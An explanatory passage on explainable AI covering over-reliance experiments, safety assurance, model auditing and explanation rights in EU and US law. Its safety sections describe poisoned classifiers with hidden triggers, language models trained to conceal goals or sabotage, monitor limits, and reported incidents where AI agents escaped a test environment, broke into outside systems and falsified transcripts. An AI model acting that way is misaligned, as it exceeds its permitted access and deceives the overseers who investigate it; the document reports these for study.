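Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think about explanations by borrowing a technique from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt snap diagnoses. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note about its confidence. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

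The table shows how people did at choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The delays reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its suggestion still did far better than those who had. The delays made hardly any difference to the score across all meals, which suggests that losses when the AI was right offset much of the gain when it was wrong. A lender should therefore use such a delay where accepting a bad recommendation is much worse than rejecting a good one.

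People tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose between designs by asking users which they liked or trusted would probably pick the wrong one. The delays also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

Dodge and colleagues made deciding first part of a fuller procedure, adapted from the reviews US soldiers hold after an exercise. Before each stretch of a strategy game, people wrote down what they thought should happen. Afterwards they described what had happened and why, looked at the AI's explanation, and suggested improvements. People who followed this procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations without it. The researchers didn't test the prediction step separately, so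 it may not have caused the improvement.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score is simpler than an explanation, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment it worked as well as any of the explanations tested. It is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right about nine times in ten. The scores from the model that judged the reviews were badly calibrated at first, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone.

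They also combined the two remedies. The AI explained only its own answer when its confidence was high, and also gave the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. People can know that advice is doubtful without knowing the right answer. A confidence score also doesn't help with mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

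Developers can highlight uncertain passages in a language model's output or have the model express doubt in words. In the studies that Kim and colleagues review, some of these signals led users to rely on the model more appropriately and others didn't.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller proposes a more radical change, which he calls *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI would give people evidence for and against the options they are considering, instead of recommending a decision and justifying it. A loan officer who suspects that an applicant will default would ask for the evidence on both sides and then decide, without seeing a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan.

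One way to measure the evidence is its *weight*, which compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of a fact = ln [P(fact, if the borrower defaults) / P(fact, if the borrower repays)]

Suppose 40% of borrowers who defaulted had a missed payment on file, compared with 10% of those who repaid. A missed payment then has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of default. If 60% of defaulters and 90% of repayers had a steady job, having one has a weight of about −0.4, which favours repayment. The officer can add up the weights only if the facts are independent among defaulters and among repayers. High debt and missed payments may well not be independent, and the officer would then need a single weight for the combination.

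In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to make mistakes by relying on the AI too little. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to photographs of skin, showing a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

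Evaluative AI needs people with the time and knowledge to form hypotheses. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale, and a branch that handles hundreds of small loans a day might be such a case. Offering alternatives isn't enough by itself, since people in the 2026 experiment with 122 questions saw two candidate answers and still adopted wrong ones more than half the time.

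That experiment also tried giving people parts of the problem to solve without showing them the model's answers. This avoided the lopsided pattern, but left people about as accurate as they were without help. *AutoAnalysis* gives more support to dividing up the work, because experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results. That comparison has the same weakness as the one for explanations, because the tasks researchers divide up may be the ones that suit teamwork.

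### Building systems that deserve trust

Kästner, Langer and colleagues argued in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021) that engineers should aim primarily at trustworthiness, because explanations don't reliably increase trust and the trust they do create may be undeserved. In their view, explanations can still help make a system trustworthy. For instance, a developer who learns from an explanation that a model treats asthma as protective can repair the model before any doctor relies on it, so the benefit doesn't depend on a busy user noticing the mistake.

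This is the right priority, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose engineers improve the AI in the worked example from 80% to 90% accuracy, but users still accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. The team's score rises only from 74% to 77%, because of every 100 answers, users now reject 18 right ones to catch 5 wrong ones. Users need to learn that the system has improved, and they may learn that better from a published record of its accuracy than from explanations of single cases.

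To check whether users' trust depends on a system's quality, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring the trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The lender could do this with old applications, so that no customer is affected. If officers accept 85% of the formula's recommendations, and still accept 83% after a tester has secretly replaced them with random ones, their trust barely depends on the formula's quality. The lender could then repeat the test with explanations shown. If the gap between the two acceptance rates widens, the explanations are helping officers tell a good system from a bad one. If both rates rise together, the explanations are only making officers more compliant.

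## What explanations contribute to safety

Somebody may die if a doctor or driver accepts bad advice from an AI, whereas a loan officer who accepts a bad score may cost somebody money. When lives are at risk, engineers can't count on users to catch every mistake. They try to make a system safe before anyone depends on it and to limit the harm if it fails, and explanations might help with both.

### Safety, hazards and assurance cases

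Glinz calls a system *safe* if it is unlikely enough to cause harm. A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm. If a program decides which pneumonia patients can go home, one hazard is that it rates someone who needs intensive care as low-risk. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm from each is, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Safety differs from accuracy because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose two programs each assess 1,000 patients. The first makes 50 mistakes, all of them unnecessary hospital stays. The second makes 30, but 10 of them send a seriously ill patient home. The second program is more accurate, at 97% against 95%, but the first is almost certainly safer. Safety also depends on things outside the program. The second program might be acceptable if a doctor examined everyone before discharge, and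 the first might become dangerous in an epidemic, when unnecessary stays would fill the beds.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Supporting such a case is one of four ways in which explanations might reduce harm, and each requires something different of them:

| Use of the explanation | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
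| Finding faults before release | A fault changes the explanation in a way people notice, even if they weren't looking for that fault |
| Helping an operator step in | It arrives in time and helps the operator tell bad advice from good in the case at hand |
| Investigating an accident | It is accurate about what the system did on that occasion, and rests on records that nobody has altered |
| Supporting an assurance case | It is evidence for a specific claim, and somebody has tested the method that produced it |

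### Faults that people are looking for

DARPA's programme reported success in detecting *poisoned* image classifiers. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training data. The classifier then works normally except when a picture contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then it gives the label the attacker wants. Ordinary tests miss the problem because their pictures don't contain the trigger. According to Turek, a person using an explanation tool from the programme detected poisoned classifiers better in September 2020 than the automated systems of the time did alone. Turek recommends using automated systems for a first pass and leaving the final decision to a person.

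Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, describe a user study in which the tool helped people identify poisoned classifiers much better than traditional explanation methods did. But the participants knew what kind of fault to look for, and the method covers only triggers that are small patches in a picture.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on models with several kinds of fault. In one test, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could then sort pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. Heat maps from attribution methods correctly highlighted the background. In another test, the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures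 the wrong label. The heat maps for those pictures looked much the same as they did with the right labels, so they would not have helped to find the errors.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a model that relied on the pictures' backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers said the heat maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. The testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong.

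### Faults that nobody suspects

Developers often don't know what might be wrong with a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To reproduce this, they added such a tag to the training X-rays of one age group, so that a network meant to estimate age from hand bones could use the tag instead. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

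The study tested attributions, concept activation vectors and influence functions. Attributions and concept vectors could confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes if someone thought to test for it, but they were less effective at detecting reliance on the blur. Attributions also highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it, which could lead a developer to reject a sound model.

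A heat map can highlight a tag only in a picture that contains one, and an engineer who hasn't thought of tags has no reason to choose those pictures. The lender would have the same problem if a network had learned to refuse applicants from one branch, because explanations of refusals at the other branches would not reveal this.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers told some of them which faults might be present. The median ratings were:

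| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. Only the group given both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. A company that released every model its testers didn't reject would have released this one in all the other conditions.

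*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown faults of this kind, but in forms that people can't see. Software might be able to detect this information, but until it does so reliably, a developer who finds nothing odd in a set of heat maps has learned little about whether the model is safe.

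### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

A language model can be harder to inspect because it may conceal a fault when asked about it. In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained the model to exploit biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

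Such an exercise lets researchers compare an investigation's findings with a known answer. But *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and that some auditors are more skilled than others. This makes it hard to tell how much a particular tool helped.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got around this by using an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start afresh each time. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

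The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools had another AI write many varied prompts and collect the model's responses, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, and made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find patterns in activations, gave little benefit on any group.

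The investigating agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on an automated auditing benchmark, agents that could read activations translated into words outperformed those that couldn't.

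Auditors can also catch some faults from behaviour alone. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher, given two hours to review the results, identified all five correctly. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single transcripts got lost in the summaries. The saboteurs didn't try to hide, so the experiment doesn't show that an audit would catch one that did.

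### Helping an operator step in

An *operator* is somebody who supervises a system while it works and can overrule it, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program or a driver in a partly automated car. An explanation can show the operator that the system has misread the situation, but reading it takes time and attention. A driver who spends two seconds reading an explanation at 108 km/h travels 60 metres in that time.

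In 2015 Koo and colleagues tested short spoken messages in a driving simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the car. The useful messages described the road, which drivers could check by looking up. An account of how the car's neural network had detected the obstacle would have been much harder to use.

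Information can also pass from people to the system. Turek reports that self-driving systems became safer when people gave them advice as written rules, which can supply knowledge of the world that the systems had not learned in training. This safety benefit doesn't depend on a driver understanding an explanation in an emergency.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. That difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps gave clinicians little protection against biased advice.

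This is the over-reliance found in many experiments on trust, and here it harms patients. *To explain or not to explain?* also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. A doctor might then treat a feature that the model merely associates with the illness. Operators are better protected if the system also has safeguards that don't depend on anyone reading an explanation, such as a limit on how far it can change a drug dose.

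### Ghassemi's case for testing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A doctor needs to know whether the model's advice is right for this patient.
2. Current methods don't show this. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the model could have responded to signs of pneumonia there, to the outline of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner.
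3. Doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves, so the heat map can reassure them when it shouldn't.
4. Testing a model thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, measures directly how well it works.

They conclude that hospitals should rely on such testing and that nobody should require explanations before a model is used. They go further than London, who argues that doctors often use treatments they can't explain, by adding that explanations can do harm when they falsely reassure doctors.

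One reply is that testing can miss problems too. Researchers found the asthma error in the pneumonia models by reading one of the models, and more tests on the same kind of records would not have exposed it. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations this way, to reject implausible models before a trial. An accurate model can also do little for patients if doctors ignore or misapply its good advice, which only a test with doctors would reveal.

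The two sides disagree less than the title of Ghassemi's article suggests. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Ghassemi and colleagues are right about the bedside, where a doctor has one patient, little time and no way to check a heat map. A developer, by contrast, can compare thousands of explanations and test each suspicion by changing the input. But the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues show that developers can miss faults too, so examining explanations should supplement testing and never replace any of it.

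### Investigating accidents

After an accident, investigators want to know what the system did, why it did it and whether it could happen again. They know which event to explain and have more time than a driver or doctor, but they depend on whatever records exist.

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evidence available to them consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, and it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

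According to the published reports, nobody examined the main model's activations, and METR could not question the model afterwards. Henry concludes that investigators need evidence beyond what a system writes about itself. That is reasonable, but activations would not have been easy to use either. Google DeepMind's team had warned in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. At a minimum, developers should store transcripts where agents can't alter them and keep the exact version of the model so that investigators can run it again.

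Investigators can test an explanation by rerunning the model. In another incident that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. One possible explanation was that the model didn't realise the target was real. In October the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario, this time telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which counts against that explanation.

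Explaining a model's behaviour explains only part of an accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this incident and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It attributes them partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and partly to failures of operational security. In the three other incidents, the models had internet access because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. Correcting that setting would have prevented the harm even if nobody understood the models.

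### Building an assurance case

Safety engineers normally check software against a specification, but a model trained on patient records has no complete specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) examines how explanations could help fill this gap. Its example is a system that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator. A patient who comes off too early may need emergency treatment to breathe, while one who stays on too long faces a higher risk of infection and lung damage.

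An assurance case starts with a *claim*, divides it into smaller claims by means of an *argument*, and supports each of these with *evidence*. For the ventilator system, the main claim might be that its advice is acceptably safe in one hospital's intensive care unit, provided that a doctor makes the final decision. The argument could then take each hazard in turn. For the hazard that a patient comes off too early, part of the case might look like this:

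| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system rarely recommends removal too early | Results for recent patients from the same unit | Too few patients with rare conditions |
| Its advice depends on medically relevant facts | Attributions for many patients, reviewed by doctors and checked by changing the inputs | An unfaithful method, or a fault the reviewers didn't think of |
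| Doctors notice when its advice is wrong | An experiment with doctors that includes wrong advice | Doctors who are busier on the ward than in the experiment |
| Staff will notice if performance declines | Monthly comparisons of advice with outcomes | A delay before the outcomes are known |

Explanations directly support only the second claim. If the attributions showed that the advice depended on which nurse entered the data, the engineers would have reason to doubt the whole case. If they showed only oxygen levels and breathing rates, the case would be slightly stronger, but the system could still misjudge patients by giving those facts the wrong weight. Jia and colleagues likewise concluded that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient by themselves.

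The pieces of evidence also have to be somewhat independent. If the test results and the attributions come from the same records, a gap in those records can affect both. For example, if the unit has never treated pregnant patients, neither will show how the system would treat one. An engineer who counted them as two separate reasons for confidence would overestimate the system's safety.

### What standards and guidance ask for

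The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that separates explanations by their users, since an explanation that suits an accident investigator could distract a pilot. Developers and investigators need to find out how a system produced its results, which also requires the system to record data in operation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need understandable, relevant information at the right moment and in the right detail.

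ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicle functions that affect safety. It calls for an assurance argument, which can draw on explanations as well as other evidence, such as tests and data on the vehicle's performance in use. In medicine, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on guiding principles in 2021 that emphasise how well people and the AI perform together and whether people can interpret the model's output. A manufacturer that followed these principles would have to run experiments like Jabbour's before relying on heat maps to protect patients.

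### Internal readings and monitors for frontier models

Developers of the most advanced language models also assess their safety before release, and some of the evidence now comes from the models' activations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. That model often identified tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them might not have carried over to real use. When researchers weakened the activations that represented being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

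Findings like these can weaken an assurance case more easily than they can complete one. If auditors find that a model suspects it is being tested, they know to discount its good behaviour in that test, but finding no sign of suspicion may just mean that they missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

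This work has become more urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, Lindsey gave this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Another was the need to investigate incidents such as the July attack, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

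Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for *monitors*, programs that check a model for signs of trouble while people use it. A monitor doesn't have to explain everything the model does, but because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms would be genuine. The monitor could still be useful, since people or other programs can review a thousand conversations much more easily than a million, but shutting down every flagged conversation would interrupt about a thousand harmless ones.

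The real error rates are also uncertain. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Lindsey thinks Anthropic's tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. An AI company that uses such tools therefore still needs to restrict what its models can access, so that a model can't get into somebody else's systems when monitoring misses something.

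## What explanations contribute to accountability

Somebody should be held accountable when an organisation does harm despite taking every reasonable precaution, or when a system treats people unfairly even though it works exactly as its developers intended.

### Someone who answers and someone who judges

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, where the actor might be a minister and the forum a parliament, a court or an audit office. In the loan example, the lender is the actor, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints).

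The refused applicant can also ask questions and judge the answers, but has little power to impose consequences. An explanation helps the applicant mainly by showing whether they have a case to take to a forum with more power to impose them.

Bovens distinguishes accountability from merely providing information by the possibility of consequences. The forum need not impose those consequences itself. An audit office, for example, may only be able to expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. People also use "accountable" as a compliment for organisations that behave responsibly. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this accountability as a virtue, as opposed to accountability as a mechanism. A lender can have the virtue without the mechanism if it treats customers well but nobody could call it to account if it stopped doing so.

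Openness alone does not make an institution accountable. If the lender publishes its formula on a website, no forum has to examine it and the lender doesn't have to defend it. Accountability also differs from *liability*, a legal duty to compensate for harm, and from *blame*, a judgement that somebody did wrong. A court can order a manufacturer to compensate someone hurt by a defective product no matter how careful the manufacturer was. A regulator may question the lender and conclude that it did nothing wrong, and a newspaper may blame a loan officer who never had a chance to answer.

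A model can produce an explanation, but it cannot be the accountable party because it cannot lose a licence or pay a fine. The people who built, chose or used it have to answer for what it does.

### Explaining a score and justifying its use

Bovens's definition requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as explain it. The arithmetic explains the score of 30 but doesn't justify the extra deduction for having both problems. To justify the deduction, the lender needs evidence that such borrowers default more often, and an argument that this is a fair reason to refuse them. It may also have to defend using a formula at all, perhaps by showing that its officers made worse or less consistent decisions without one.

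A decision can be explained perfectly even if nobody could justify it. If a lender's scoring formula took 10 points from members of a particular religion, the lender could explain every score exactly and would still be breaking the law. Conversely, a lender might use a neural network that nobody understands to refuse an applicant whose income plainly wouldn't cover the repayments. The lender could justify a refusal on those facts, but couldn't show that the network's refusal was based on them.

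*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that justification should come first. That is the right priority when a regulator is judging a lender's policy, but an applicant whose file contains an error first needs to find out what the lender relied on.

### When the law asks people for reasons

People make most decisions without explaining them to anybody, and the law usually leaves them alone. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined when it doesn't, and identified three conditions:

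1. Somebody acted on the decision, and it affected a person other than the decision maker.
2. It is worth knowing whether the decision was a mistake, for instance because somebody could then correct it or compensate the person.
3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as poor information, an outcome that makes no sense or doubts about the decision maker's integrity.

In US employment law, a worker who alleges discrimination usually has to present facts that suggest it before the employer has to give a reason for its decision.

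The refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is hard to apply to automated decisions, because people may need an explanation before they can suspect anything. An applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment doesn't know about it until the lender mentions it. It therefore makes sense to give every refused applicant a right to reasons, without first requiring grounds for suspicion.

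According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a useful explanation should tell people which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases had different outcomes. None of this requires reading a model's parameters. They conclude that AI systems should, for now, meet roughly the same standard of explanation as people. A person can answer an unexpected question after making a decision, but developers have to plan for an AI system's explanations, for instance by storing its inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also treat explanation as one tool of accountability, alongside statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees.

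The standard of explanation we expect from people is a sensible minimum for machines, but there is a case for asking more of machines because their explanations are easier to test. If a lender says its formula rejected an applicant because of a missed payment, it can rerun the formula without the missed payment in seconds to see whether that was the real reason, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision.

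### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects (Article 22). If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or because the person consented, that person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

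In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed this in a 2017 paper. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Wachter and her colleagues argued that Article 22 gives people a right to avoid certain decisions, not to have them explained. Organisations must provide some of the information about the "logic" of automated decisions when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. The three concluded that people had only a limited right to be told how the system works in general.

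Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 do give a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". In their view, information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the academic debate over whether the right existed lasted six years.

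On the narrow reading, the lender could tell everyone in advance that it considers jobs, debts and missed payments, and say nothing more after refusing an applicant. On the broader reading, it would have to tell that applicant how their own job, debts and missed payments led to the refusal.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The case that settled the main question concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an adviser's opinion to the EU Court of Justice, the information the agency gave her showed a particularly high credit rating, while in her actual profile she had no creditworthiness at all.

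The operator had refused the contract, but the agency had produced the score, so each could have told CK to ask the other. The Court had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that people in CK's position can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reproduces the text of the ruling in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025). Because of the word "actually", a plausible account of how credit scores usually work is not enough, and the explanation has to be faithful in the explainable AI sense.

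According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. Sending an algorithm is not enough. Nor is a detailed description of every step, according to the judgment as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says no*, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the lender's automated system refused our applicant, the lender would be unwise to send only its formula, even though the formula is short.

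A harder question was how CK could check what the agency told her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she needed the formula and that the agency should supply data on at least 25 comparable people for testing the explanation against other cases. Richard de la Tour agreed that she must be able to verify that the stated method led to the result, but did not think she was entitled to an algorithm that only specialists could follow.

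The agency had also argued that its algorithm was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information altogether. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Member states can't make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian law did.

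This keeps a forum informed even when the applicant is not. But as the Austrian court had pointed out, a person who doesn't see the details may be unable to check them or challenge the decision. The applicant then depends on an official having the time and skill to examine the formula.

On the main question, the Court agreed with Selbst and Powles. The right still applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a lender whose officers actually reconsider each recommendation may fall outside it. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a lender to argue that it falls outside the right if its officers merely approve whatever the score suggests.

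### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, these must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

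AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. However, Article 86 applies only where the GDPR or another EU law does not already give an applicant the same right.

Article 86 appears to be available to applicants already, though its start date is less clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable. It moved most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended provision on dates, *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. That date appears to apply to Article 86 because it is in Chapter IX, which the postponement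 doesn't cover.

But the rule that makes credit scoring legally "high-risk" is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system has that status before December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in the Act's annex. The applicant's reading fits the text of the timetable better, but the lender's argument is strong enough to make the outcome uncertain.

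### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

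According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must name the actual factor that counted against an applicant but need not describe how or why it did, so the lender can comply without justifying its decision. If the factor was the age of the applicant's car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate and specific reasons. Lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate. In 2023, it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason is different.

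Such guidance is easy to reverse, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty that the two circulars interpreted comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it remains whatever the circulars' standing, and it has no exception for complex models.

### Three notices for one refusal

Suppose our applicant has never missed a payment, but the lender's records wrongly show one. The lender could send any of these notices:

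| Kind of notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attribution | "You scored 30, and the pass mark is 50. The average applicant scores 52.5. Compared with the average, your steady job added 10 points, your high debt took off 16.25 and your recent missed payment took off 16.25." |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved your application if you had not had high debt, or if you had not had a recent missed payment." |
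| Statement of reasons | "We refused your application because of high debt and a recent missed payment." |

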